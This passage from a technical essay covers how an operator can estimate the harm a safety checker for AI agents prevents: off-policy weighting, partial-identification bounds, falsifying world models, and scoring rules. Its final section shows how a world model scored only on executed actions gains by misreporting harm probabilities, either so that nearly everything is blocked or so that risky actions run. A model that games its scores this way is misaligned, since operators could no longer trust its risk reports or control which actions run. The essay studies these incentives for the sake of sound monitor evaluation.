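A propensity slightly above zero avoids this bias but makes the estimate erratic. Some checkers may have such propensities by accident, since a language model can give the same proposal different scores. Suppose each of the 500 rejected actions really had a 1% chance of running. About five would run, and about two of those would do harm. Each harm would have a weight of 100, so two harms would give the correct estimate of 200 for H, but one would give 100 and three would give 300. There is also a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that no harmful action would run, which would give an estimate of zero.

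In general, the standard deviation of the estimate of H is √(H(1 − p)/p):

| Propensity | Weight of each harm | Standard deviation when H = 200 | Chance of an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 42 | negligible |
| 1% | 100 | 141 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 447 | 82% |
| 0 | none | 0 | 100% |

The estimate becomes more erratic as the propensity falls. When the propensity reaches zero, the estimate is perfectly stable but always wrong. A standard 95% confidence interval for the weighted harm rate, calculated from the original log, would run from roughly 0.1% to 0.3%, far below 2.19%. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, warn that standard methods tend to "fail silently" when there is little usable data.

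A good model reduces the variance of the doubly robust estimate. With propensities of 1%, the estimate of H is right on average whatever the model predicts, but its standard deviation is 109 if the model predicts 0.4 for every rejected action and 156 if it predicts 0.9. The model that predicts 0.9 is poor enough to make the estimate less precise than simple weighting.

Analysts also cap large weights, which, as Taufiq explains, reduces variance but adds bias. With a cap of 10, the two expected harms would count as 20 instead of 200. Another common practice is trimming, which leaves out cases with very low propensities. Ma and colleagues simulated this and found that the doubly robust estimator had very wide confidence intervals when overlap was poor, while the trimmed version moved away from the true value. If the operator trims everything the checker would almost certainly reject, the estimate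 also describes only the remaining proposals, which the operator already knew about.

### Sequences of actions

Agents usually work in sequences of steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the checker rejects each step independently with 5% probability. The chance that it rejects none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of sequences contain at least one step with no data. For 50-step tasks, the figure is 92%.

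Rejections probably cluster in certain tasks. If the checker rejects 5% of all steps, the share of 20-step sequences with at least one rejection could range from 5%, if it rejects every step in those sequences, to 100%, if it rejects one step in each.

The log also lacks the steps that would have followed the rejected action. SafePred's agent revises its plan after a rejection, so the later steps start from a situation that "run everything" would not have produced. If the agent proposed deleting an old backup at step 4 and the checker stopped it, steps 5 to 20 show the agent working on a machine that still has the backup. The 36% of sequences without a rejection don't supply the missing steps, because in those tasks the agent never proposed anything the checker considered dangerous.

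Small propensities also do more damage over a sequence, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. Sachdeva and colleagues note that the variance of methods that rely on such weights grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the 5% of steps that the checker normally rejects had a 10% chance of running, and so a weight of 10 when they did. The average squared weight per step is then 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 0.1 × 10² = 1.45. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of records by the average squared weight gives the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative. For single steps, 10,000 records are about as informative as 6,900 equally weighted ones. For 20-step sequences, the divisor is 1.45²⁰, so 10,000 records are about as informative as six equally weighted ones.

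An operator could instead simulate whole sequences in a world model, which amounts to the direct method. *Deep SPI* (2025) cautions that a world model trained on logged experience is only known to be accurate on average over that experience and may be unreliable when a new policy departs from what was logged. In its example, a policy that looks good in the model leads the real agent into a region where every action has a negative reward.

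Tests with robots have found errors of this kind. In *WorldGym* (2025), researchers added random noise to a robot policy's actions so that they no longer resembled the world model's training data. The world model significantly overestimated how well the noisy policies would perform. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that its baseline models also often overestimated success, because the simulated sequences looked plausible but didn't penalise poor actions. A checker's world model with this bias would underestimate H, whereas the model in the running example overestimates it. The operator couldn't tell from the log whether the model was underestimating or overestimating H.

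*WorldGym* did find that the model ranked the noisy policies correctly. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) explains how this can happen. If a model underestimates every policy by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Even so, the paper's proposed method uses the world model only to decide which comparisons to make first, and it rules out a policy only based on real outcomes.

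A checker's operator needs to know how many extra harms a looser threshold would cause, to weigh them against the useful work the checker is blocking. Correctly ranking thresholds by harm would not help much. If we ignore any harm that follows a rejection, running more of the same proposals can't reduce the number of harms, so the operator already knows that a looser threshold is at least as harmful as a stricter one.

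### Restricting the choice of policies

Sachdeva and colleagues studied several responses to missing overlap. The simplest is to forbid every option that the logging policy never took. A checker with a fixed threshold could then only keep that threshold or adopt a stricter one. This approach requires no assumption about the rejected actions, because none of them would run, but it can't reveal that a rejection was unnecessary. It did poorly in their experiments, probably because the best options were often forbidden.

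They preferred a softer limit, under which a new policy may take untested options in at most a share κ of cases. Suppose 100 of the 500 rejected actions scored between 0.7 and 0.8. With κ at 1%, the operator could consider raising the threshold to 0.8, which would run 100 untested actions out of 10,000, but not running everything. This approach assumes that the operator can tolerate whatever the untested actions might do, which is a strong assumption when harms are rare. If all 100 actions turned out to be harmful, harms per 10,000 proposals would rise from 19 to 119.

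Sachdeva and colleagues also prove that the average weight in the log and the untested share add up to 1, so analysts can calculate the untested share from the average weight. For "run everything", the average weight is 0.95 and the untested share is 0.05. This check works only if the log keeps the rejected proposals. If the operator had deleted them, the log would have 9,500 entries with an average weight of 1, and there would be no sign that anything was missing.

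In tests on image classification and credit-card fraud data, the softer limit and the doubly robust method both did well. Sachdeva and colleagues then gave the reward model fewer input features. The doubly robust method and the others that relied on the model did substantially worse, while the softer limit was unaffected because it doesn't use a model. These experiments mostly measured how good the chosen policy was. Validating a checker requires an accurate estimate of the policy's harm rate, and a method can choose a good policy without providing one.

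Statisticians have other ways of replacing an unanswerable question with a similar one they can answer, and *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) lists several. For example, they can ask what would happen if everyone's odds of receiving a treatment doubled, rather than what would happen if everyone received it. This assumes the answer to the milder question is still useful. This approach doesn't help with a deterministic checker, because doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero.

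### Assuming the worst

Sachdeva and colleagues also tested giving every untested option the worst possible outcome. The operator would then treat all 500 rejected actions as harmful and put the harm rate at 5.19%. This assumption is cautious for deciding whether to loosen the checker, but it is the most generous one possible for judging the checker, because it makes precision 100%.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) deals with pre-trial risk scores. These are often fixed rules that always give the same action for the same inputs, so the data contain no outcomes for the alternative. The paper's method evaluates a new rule under the worst outcomes consistent with the data, and limits the probability that it will do worse than the existing rule.

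In reinforcement learning, where software learns to make decisions from rewards, this kind of caution is called pessimism. Researchers choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value, so a policy with little data behind it is chosen only if its estimated value is very high. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that a learner can then do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) likewise describes recent guarantees that require overlap only for the optimal policy.

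Sachdeva and colleagues had objected to a similar assumption in earlier work because nobody can test it. The best policy may depend on options missing from the log. For a checker, the best threshold may be looser than the present one. The log doesn't cover looser thresholds, so a sufficiently pessimistic method will recommend keeping the present one even if a looser one would be better.

### Extrapolating with extra information

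Several recent methods use data that the standard estimators ignore. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, observes that overlap often fails because a system has hard eligibility rules or safety constraints, as most checkers do. When Tamano increased the share of simulated cases in which the logging policy always took the same option, the errors of all three standard estimators rose sharply, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

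DOLCE calculates weights using an earlier situation instead of the current one. A checker may never run a proposal that scores 0.8, but three steps earlier the agent may have been in an ordinary situation from which most proposals do run. The propensity given that earlier situation is above zero. DOLCE stayed nearly unbiased in the simulation, which Tamano designed to give the earlier situations the necessary overlap. On real intensive-care records, DOLCE and the standard estimators all estimated about 0.95, but nobody knows the true value.

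DOLCE also assumes that the model's error doesn't vary with the current situation once the earlier situation and the decision are fixed. A checker could easily violate this assumption, because the model may be accurate about ordinary commands and wrong about alarming ones. In the running example, suppose the earlier situations are uninformative, so every accepted action gets a weight of 1/0.95. The model's errors on accepted actions average zero, so the correction is zero and DOLCE also returns 4.69%.

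*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) uses data from elsewhere. A hospital that has never used a treatment can learn from similar hospitals that have, and a company with a strict checker might likewise learn from one with a looser checker. If 20 of 50 comparable actions did harm at the other company, the operator would estimate H at 200. If only 5 did harm because the other company keeps better backups, the estimate would be 50. The method assumes that the model makes the same errors in both places. Natsubori and colleagues suggest grouping places by their average outcomes, which generally worked well in their experiments. But two companies could have the same harm rate among accepted actions and very different rates among rejected ones.

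*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different source of variation, which is how users click on ranked lists such as search results. Even if a website always shows the same list, users click on different items. In the paper's example, the third item has a 20% chance of a click under the old policy and a 48% chance under the new one, so each click on it gets a weight of 2.4. The method assumes that every item users might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one, and that the value of a click doesn't depend on the other items. A blocked action has no chance of being carried out unless someone can override the checker, and people who override it may have reasons that nobody logs. The operator could also create that chance by randomising the checker, though *Logging Policy Design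 for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that giving every option some chance means taking undesirable ones.

Ma and colleagues accept that analysts will extrapolate, and they work out how quickly outcomes would have to change with the inputs to overturn a conclusion. They use ordinary confidence intervals where there is overlap. Elsewhere they assume a limit on that rate of change and relax the limit until the conclusion fails.

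Suppose harm followed 1% of accepted actions with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and 4% of those with scores between 0.6 and 0.7. The operator wants to claim that H is below 100, which means a harm rate below 20% among the rejected actions. Their average score is 0.85, or 0.2 above the middle of the last band with data. Leaving sampling error aside, the claim holds if the harm rate rises by less than 8 percentage points for each 0.1 of score. It rose by only 3 points between the two bands below the threshold, so the claim looks reasonable. For H to be 200, the harm rate would have to rise by about 18 points per 0.1 above the threshold, six times as fast as it did below.

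## What can be bounded or refuted without seeing the outcome

The estimates in the last section depend on assumptions about what the rejected actions would have done. An operator can still calculate the lowest and highest possible harm rates without these assumptions. Statisticians call this partial identification, and its best-known result comes from *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990).

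### Filling in the best and worst case

Manski's method is to fill in every missing outcome twice, first with the lowest value it could have and then with the highest. A rejected action would have been either harmless (0) or harmful (1), so in the notation of the last section the two averages are:

lowest harm rate = (1/n) Σ AᵢYᵢ

highest harm rate = (1/n) Σ [AᵢYᵢ + (1 − Aᵢ)]

If all 10,000 proposals had run, between 19 and 519 would have done harm, a rate of 0.19% to 5.19%. Inverse propensity weighting gave one or the other of these rates, depending on which outcome the operator coded as 0. The gap of 5 percentage points equals the share of proposals that the checker rejected. Every outcome is missing for the rejected actions, so their harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

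More data of the same kind would hardly narrow this range, which is not a confidence interval. If we treat the 10,000 proposals as a random sample of what the agent might propose, sampling error widens the range to about 0.10% to 5.63%. With a million proposals in the same proportions, most of the sampling error would disappear, but the range would still be about 5 percentage points wide, from about 0.18% to 5.23%.

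The method also needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that a known limit on the outcome implies a limit on its average. If the checker rejects 5% of proposals and no rejected action could have cost more than $10,000, the rejected actions would add between $0 and $500 to the average cost per proposal. Without a known maximum, the method can't give an upper limit on the average.

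Percentiles don't have this problem, and Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) gives bounds for them too. In the log, 9,481 proposals did no damage, so the median and 94th-percentile costs are both $0, however expensive the rejected actions would have been. But most of the damage that a checker is supposed to prevent lies beyond the 94th percentile.

The bounds also cannot show that the checker prevents more harm than it causes. Rejecting an action can itself do harm, for example when a blocked security update leaves a machine exposed. If the 500 rejections caused 6 such harms and running the actions would have caused H, running them instead would change the total by H − 6, which could be anything from −6 to +494. Without further assumptions, the range for this effect always includes zero.

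### Why a log cannot certify a simulator

The operator could ask whether the checker's world model is right, instead of asking for the harm rate. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for digital twins, which are simulations designed, like a checker's world model, to predict how a real process will respond to actions.

The definition requires a correct twin's simulated outcomes to have the same probabilities as the real outcomes would have, for every starting situation and every possible sequence of actions, including actions nobody has taken. The twin does not have to predict individual cases. If a command would crash 40% of servers that look identical at the start, a correct twin simulates a crash in 40% of its runs but does not have to identify which servers would crash.

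Cornish and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no amount of observational data can establish that a digital twin is correct. The proof constructs a second process that matches the real one whenever people took the sequence of actions in question, but assigns that sequence a different outcome in the cases where they did something else. Nobody observed those outcomes, so both processes produce the same data, even though a twin that is correct for one is wrong for the other.

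The checker's log is the same whether none or all of the 500 rejected actions would have done harm, so any test based only on that log would give the world model the same result in both cases.

### Testing for errors instead

Cornish and colleagues therefore try to prove twins wrong, an approach they borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper. They look for a statement that must be true if the twin is correct, and check whether the data contradict it. Manski's bounds provide such statements, because a correct twin's average prediction must fall within them.

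Suppose that agents proposed restarting a certain kind of server 1,000 times, that 700 of the restarts ran, and that 210 of those did harm. If all 1,000 had run, the harm rate would have been between 21% and 51%. Leaving sampling error aside, a world model that predicts 60% is wrong, regardless of how anyone decided which restarts to run. A model that predicts 40% passes this test, but so does one that predicts 25%, so passing is only weak evidence that a model is correct.

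The power of the test depends on how wide the bounds are. If Q_lo and Q_up are the lower and upper bounds on the average outcome, and y_lo and y_up are the lowest and highest possible outcomes, then:

(Q_up − Q_lo) / (y_up − y_lo) = 1 − P(action taken)

70% of the server restarts ran, so the bounds cover 30% of the possible range. Cornish and colleagues also prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without extra assumptions, because the unseen outcomes could always produce either extreme and still be consistent with the data.

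For a sequence of actions, the probability in the formula is the probability that the entire sequence was taken. In the earlier example, about 64% of 20-step tasks contained a rejected step, so the bounds on how 20-step tasks would end without the checker span about 64% of the possible range.

Cornish and colleagues' main technical contribution is a set of bounds that makes long sequences of actions easier to test. Manski's bounds can group cases only by information recorded before the first action, because later readings depend on which actions people took. The new bounds also use later readings, up to the point where the recorded actions differ from the sequence being tested. For example, a sequence of treatments may be rare among patients in general but common among older patients whose blood pressure stays low, and the bounds for that group will be narrower.

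### A test on sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source program that simulates the human body. The real data came from 11,677 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, who had been in intensive care at a Boston hospital. They used 583 of the patients' records to decide what to test and the other 11,094 to run the tests.

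The records covered each patient's first four hours in intensive care. Each hour's action combined a dose of intravenous fluids with a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each dose had five levels, so there were 25 possible actions. The researchers grouped patients by sex, age and whether the quantity under test was above or below its median. They gave simulated patients the same doses and compared the average results with the bounds for real patients. The bounds need a highest and a lowest value, so the researchers cut off extreme readings on both sides.

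This gave 1,442 hypotheses. Half were that Pulse's average was not too low, and half were that it was not too high. The test rejected 85 of them (6%), with the chance of even one false rejection limited to 5%. The rejected hypotheses involved nine quantities, including the blood concentrations of chloride, sodium and potassium. Manski's original bounds led to 22 rejections out of 690 hypotheses (3%). One of the 22 involved a quantity not among those nine, the pressure of oxygen in the arteries.

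The rejections also showed that Pulse consistently put chloride concentration and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high. A developer can use that information, and a doctor can trust those outputs less.

Cornish and colleagues show that simply comparing simulated patients with the real patients who received the same doses can mislead. The patients who received a treatment may not be typical of everyone who might have received it, and only the bounds account for that. In one example, Pulse's bicarbonate readings looked close to the real ones, but the test proved them wrong at the first hour. In another, the readings were further apart, but the test found no error.

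### Predictions that no log can refute

The sepsis test had plenty of variation in doses. Even the rarest of the 25 dose combinations occurred in 145 of the 46,708 patient-hours. The researchers also tested only sequences of doses that at least one patient in the first group had received.

A checker with a fixed threshold blocks every action that scores above it. Such an action has zero probability of being taken, so the formula gives a relative width of 1, and the bounds on the harm rate are 0 and 100%. Every possible prediction falls within those bounds. Cornish and colleagues account for this by checking, before they test a hypothesis, that the data contain at least one case from the relevant group in which someone took the actions in question. If there isn't one, they don't reject the hypothesis at any significance level.

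A world model therefore passes whether it predicts harm in 90% of the rejected actions or in 10%. However large the log is, the operator can't certify or refute the model's predictions about rejected actions.

The operator can still refute a prediction about all 10,000 proposals together, but only if it is wrong about the accepted actions. If the model from the last section, which expected 450 harms among the rejected actions, also expected 95 among the accepted ones, its total would be 545, which is above the maximum of 519. Any prediction for the rejected actions has to be between 0 and 500, so the total can fall outside the range of 19 to 519 only if the prediction for the accepted actions is wrong. The operator could have found that error more easily by comparing 95 with the 19 harms found among the accepted actions.

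Rare exceptions would not help this test much. If 1% of the rejected actions had run and 40% of those had done harm, Manski's bounds would be 0.4% and 99.4%. Weighting by the propensity would give 40% on average, although the estimate would be erratic. Manski's bounds are so wide because they allow that someone may have chosen which actions to run using information that isn't in the log.

### Hidden reasons and missing cases

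Cornish and colleagues illustrate that possibility with a fleet of cars. Drivers know whether their brake pads are old, but the data don't record it. Hard braking stops a car with new pads but makes a car with old pads skid, so drivers with old pads avoid it.

Suppose 60% of the cars have new pads, and their drivers always brake hard while the others never do. In the data, hard braking works every time, but if everyone braked hard, it would work 60% of the time. A twin that predicts 100% matches the data perfectly, while a correct twin, which predicts 60%, looks badly wrong. Manski's bounds are 60% and 100%, so the correct twin at least passes that test.

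The age of the brake pads is a confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both which action people take and the outcome. Recording it would solve this problem, but as Cornish and colleagues point out, the weather could play the same role, and we can rarely rule out every such factor.

Off-policy evaluation normally assumes no confounding, which in medicine means, as Taufiq explains, that the data contain all the information clinicians use to choose treatments. Confounding is a common worry in medicine. For example, a doctor who sees that a patient is in pain may order a test without recording why. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, built a model of breast cancer testing that tries to infer such unrecorded factors. They withheld the women's family history of breast cancer from the model. Among the fifth of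 women with the highest inferred unrecorded risk, 15.6% had a family history, compared with 7.5% in the lowest fifth.

When an automatic checker applies a fixed threshold to a logged score, its decisions depend only on that score, so no unrecorded factor confounds them. But the log lacks overlap, as it does for the verification bias correction, because the checker rejects every action on one side of the threshold and allows every action on the other.

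Lee and Weidner (2021), in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, treat overlap and the absence of confounding as separate conditions and note that researchers can test for the first but not the second. The operator of an automatic checker knows that there is no confounding and that overlap fails.

| | Doctor or judge | Checker with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
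| Reasons for the decision | Partly unrecorded | Can all be logged |
| Similar cases treated differently | Often | Never |
| Main obstacle | Confounding | No overlap |
| Effect of recording more | Can reduce the problem | None on the missing outcomes |

Knowing that there is no confounding can narrow the bounds on harm when some similar actions run and others don't. Suppose similar proposals each have a 30% chance of running. Manski's bounds on their harm rate cover 70% of the possible range. Without confounding, an action that ran can stand in for a similar one that didn't, so an analyst comparing pairs needs worst-case values only when neither action ran, which happens in 0.7², or 49%, of pairs. Lee and Weidner develop bounds that share information within small groups in this way. But if the chance of running is zero, no group of any size contains an action that ran, and the bounds stay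 at 0 and 100%.

In one of Lee and Weidner's illustrations, the chance of treatment rises steeply with a feature x, and in 100 simulated cases nobody with x below 0.58 is treated. They suggest using Manski's bounds below that point and standard methods above it. The same approach for a checker uses recorded outcomes for actions below its threshold and the best and worst cases for actions above it, which again gives bounds of 0.19% to 5.19%.

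Confounding can still return if people can override the checker, or if the agent acts on information the world model lacks. SafePred's world model receives at most seven of the agent's recent steps, so if an agent deletes a file at step 15 because it found a backup at step 2, the world model has no record of the backup. Tests on accepted deletions could then make the world model look accurate about deletions in general, much as the data on hard braking did for the twin. The operator can reduce this problem by logging everything the agent saw.

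Confounding is also easier to rule out for computers than for patients. Cornish and colleagues prove that there is no confounding if the recorded history and the chosen actions completely determine what happens next. A simple program in a fully recorded environment might nearly meet this condition, but the record would still contain no outcomes for the actions the checker rejects.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

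The operator must make assumptions to get a range for H narrower than 0 to 500. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski's 2003 book calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". For example, assuming that rejected actions are exactly as harmful as accepted ones makes H equal to 1, but few people who bought a checker to reject harmful actions would believe that assumption.

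Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes how researchers can first find the range of values consistent with the data alone, then add assumptions and report how each one changes that range.

A natural first assumption is that harm never becomes less likely as predicted risk rises. In the riskiest accepted band, with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, 8 of 200 actions did harm, or 4%. Under this assumption, the harm rate among the rejected actions is at least 4%, so H is at least 20. The lowest possible harm rate under "run everything" then rises from 0.19% to 0.39%, and the lowest possible recall rises from zero to 51% (20 of 39). The upper limits don't change, because the harm rate above the threshold could be as high as 100%.

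The 4% figure is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for 8 harms in 200 actions runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%, so a cautious operator would claim only that H is at least about 9.

The operator can partly check this assumption. The harm rate was 1% for scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and 4% in the next band, which fits. No log can show that the pattern continues above 0.7, and there are several ways it might not:

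- The score may measure severity, as SafePred's does. An action with a disastrous but unlikely consequence could score 0.9 and be less likely to do harm than one that scores 0.65.
- Alarming commands may be mostly routine. If nearly all the agent's bulk deletions clear temporary folders, they could score high and do little harm.
- The model may rank unfamiliar cases badly. The cardiac models that Schubert and colleagues trained on tested patients ranked untested patients backwards.

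To lower the upper limit, the operator could also assume a limit on how fast the harm rate rises with the score, as Ma and colleagues do. If the rate rises by at most 10 percentage points for each 0.1 of score, the rejected actions have a harm rate of at most 24%, because their scores average 0.2 above the middle of the last accepted band. H is then between 20 and 120. This range is much more useful, but it is wrong if H is really 200, as the last section supposed, and the operator could not detect the mistake from the log.

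Another assumption is that a stronger version of an action does at least as much harm as a milder one on the same machine. Suppose the checker stops an agent from deleting a folder, the agent then deletes one file from it, and losing that file does harm. It seems safe to say that deleting the whole folder would have done at least as much. Economists call this assumption monotone treatment response, and Molinari notes that it can give informative bounds even for a treatment that nobody received. In a checker's log, each rejection followed by a harmful milder version of the rejected action would add one to the minimum for H.

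This could fail too. An agent that can't replace a whole configuration folder might replace one file and leave the system with mismatched settings. The complete change would have been safer.

### Knowing the overall harm rate

Balachandar and colleagues use a different kind of outside information, the prevalence of a disease in the whole population, which researchers already know roughly for many diseases. Their study covered 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. About 51% had a mammogram during the ten-year study period, and about 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer.

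With no information about the untested women, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 50.5%. Cancer statistics suggest it is about 2%. The 49% of women who had no test would then account for about 0.5 percentage points of that, which is a rate of roughly 1% among them.

Balachandar and colleagues built the known overall cancer rate of 2% into their model. Without it, the model learned that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts the medical evidence. Younger women in Britain rarely have mammograms without a particular reason, so those who do are at unusually high risk. Including the overall rate kept the model from assigning the same high risk to untested young women.

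Suppose the checker's operator has good reason to think that 1% to 3% of the agent's 10,000 proposals, or 100 to 300, would do harm if they all ran. Subtracting the 19 known harms leaves an H of 81 to 281.

| Assumption | H | Harm rate if everything ran | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 500 | 0.19% to 5.19% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 96% |
| Harm never falls as the score rises | 20 to 500 | 0.39% to 5.19% | 4% to 100% | 51% to 96% |
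| The same, and it rises by at most 10 points per 0.1 | 20 to 120 | 0.39% to 1.39% | 4% to 24% | 51% to 86% |
| Overall harm rate is 1% to 3% | 81 to 281 | 1% to 3% | 16% to 56% | 81% to 94% |

The data can rule out some assumptions about the overall rate but none about the rejected actions alone, a distinction Manski draws in general terms. For example, an overall rate of 6% is impossible because the maximum is 5.19%. Any rate between 0.19% and 5.19% fits the log equally well.

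A reliable figure is hard to find. Cancer registries cover whole populations, and cancer rates change slowly, but there is no equivalent for a particular agent's harmful proposals. The operator might have records from before the checker was installed, but the agent may since have been updated, been given different tasks, or learned to propose different actions because of the checker. If people stepped in to stop the worst actions during that earlier period, the outcomes of those actions are missing from the old records too.

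As with reject inference, a small error in the overall rate means a large error in precision, because the rejected actions are only 5% of proposals. Even an exact rate would give only the total number of harmful actions, not whether they scored 0.75 or 0.95, which the operator would need to know before raising the threshold to 0.8.

Balachandar and colleagues' second constraint assumes that doctors choose whom to test mostly according to real risk. For instance, they assume that a woman's height affects her chance of having a mammogram only through her risk of cancer. This is reasonable for doctors, who are trained and have examined the patient. But an operator who assumed that a checker rejects actions according to their real risk would be assuming most of what they are trying to find out.

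A wide range may still settle a decision. Molinari makes this point about policies, where the only question may be whether the effect is negative. Suppose each harmless action is worth $50 to the operator and each harmful one costs $1,000. If H of the 500 rejected actions are harmful, running them all would bring in 50 × (500 − H) − 1,000 × H dollars, which is positive only if H is 23 or less. If harm never falls as the score rises, H is at least 20, and running them could make or lose money. If the overall harm rate is between 1% and 3%, H is at least 81, and the operator would lose about $60,000 or more. But if the overall rate could be as low as 0.3%, H could be as low as 11, and the operator still couldn't tell whether running them would make money.

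## What a predictor learns when only executed actions are scored

The calculations so far take the world model's predictions as given. An operator usually trains a world model, or picks one from several, according to how well it scores. Because the model's predictions also determine which actions run, it can improve its score either by being accurate or by changing which of its predictions the operator can test. Economists and computer scientists have worked on this problem since about 2010, mostly with human experts in mind.

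### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes that the probability is q gets the best expected score only by reporting q. Economists call reporting q honesty, which for software means only that the reported probability matches the system's own best estimate.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, contrast such rules with paying an expert $5 whatever happens. That payment is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same. Some natural-looking scores are not even proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, and the true probability is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.3 but only 0.3 for reporting 0.

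All this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies what happens when it does. There may then be no correct forecast to report. If a forecast of rising Covid cases leads officials to impose social distancing, for example, cases may fall and make the forecast wrong. Forecasting what will happen under each possible response avoids this problem. A checker's world model already does something similar, since it predicts what an action will do if it runs. That prediction isn't made false when the checker blocks the action, although it does go untested.

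### A checker with a threshold of 0.10

Suppose a world model reports the probability that an action will do harm, and the checker rejects every action with a reported probability above 0.10. The operator assigns the model the Brier loss, (p − o)², for each action that runs, and zero loss for the others.

If an action has a true harm probability of 0.05 and the model reports 0.05, the action runs and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. If the model reports 0.2 instead, the checker blocks the action and the loss is zero. A model that minimises its total loss will therefore report harm probabilities high enough for the checker to block every action whose outcome is at all uncertain.

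The incentive reverses if the operator instead awards 1 − (p − o)² for each action that runs. If an action's true harm probability is 0.3, an honest report gets it blocked and scores nothing, while a report of 0.09 gets it run and scores about 0.75 on average.

| True probability | Report | Decision | Expected loss | Expected score (1 − loss, if run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Runs | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
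| 0.05 | 0.2 | Blocked | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Blocked | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | Runs | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Even if an action was certain to do harm, the model would score 0.19 by reporting 0.10. Subtracting the loss from 1 therefore moves this checker from blocking almost everything to blocking nothing, though it would make no difference to a weather forecaster, whose every forecast gets a score.

The operator can correct the decisions by giving each rejection a fixed penalty of 0.09. If the true probability q is 0.10 or less, reporting it honestly gives an average penalty of q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.09, so the model gains nothing by getting the action blocked. If q is above 0.10, the best report that still gets the action run is 0.10. Its average penalty is 0.01 + 0.8q, which is more than 0.09, so the model gets a lower penalty if the checker blocks the action.

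But every report above 0.10 receives the same penalty of 0.09. If this checker rejected 500 actions, the model could report 0.11 for all of them, implying 55 harms, or 0.99, implying 495, and get the same score. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) calls rules like this quasi-strictly proper. They reward honesty about the actions that might run, but the expert's reports about the rest don't affect the expected score. The paper proves that under any proper rule, the expert's expected score can't depend on reports about actions that have no chance of running.

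The charge also has to match the threshold. If the operator raised the threshold to 0.20 and left the charge at 0.09, an honest report of 0.15 would carry an expected penalty of about 0.13, and the model would do better by reporting a number above 0.20. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from trivial rules such as a constant score, no ordinary scoring rule is proper for every way a forecast might influence the choice of action.

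They also propose a different kind of score. The expected Brier loss has two parts:

expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the model's error. The second is the unpredictability of the outcome, which adds to the penalty unless the action is blocked. Boeken and colleagues suggest using repeated outcomes to estimate the first part alone. An accurate report for the 0.05 action would then carry no penalty on average, and reporting 0.09 for the 0.3 action would carry a penalty of 0.044. This removes the reward for both kinds of false report. However, reporting 0.2 for the 0.05 action would still carry no penalty, because the checker would block the action, so the score would neither encourage nor discourage exaggerating the risk.

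### Decision markets

Much of this theory comes from work on decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Decision markets build on prediction markets, in which experts take turns revising a public forecast. Each expert earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. A decision market has a separate forecast for each option. The decision maker reads the final forecasts, picks an option and cancels the markets for the others.

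Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that scoring only the forecasts for executed actions doesn't reward honesty. Boeken and colleagues adapt their example to the Brier score. One option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance, and the decision maker picks whichever has the better forecast. An expert who reports both honestly gets the first option chosen and has an expected loss of 0.25. An expert who reports 20% for the first option and an honest 25% for the second gets the second chosen, and has an expected loss of about 0.19 because the worse option is easier to predict.

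Chen, Kash and colleagues give an example in which predictability isn't the motive. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates as more likely to make a profit:

| | Current forecast of profit | What the last expert believes |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the expert corrects the solar forecast to 1/3, the company invests in wind and pays the expert nothing, because the expert hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar and the expert is paid for correcting that forecast. Under the quadratic score that Chen, Kash and colleagues use, a version of Brier's, the corrected forecast has an expected score of 5/9 and the old one 1/3, so the expert earns an expected 2/9 by lying. The company ends up with a one in three chance of profit instead of two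 in five, and it never finds out that the claim about wind was false.

### Every option needs some chance

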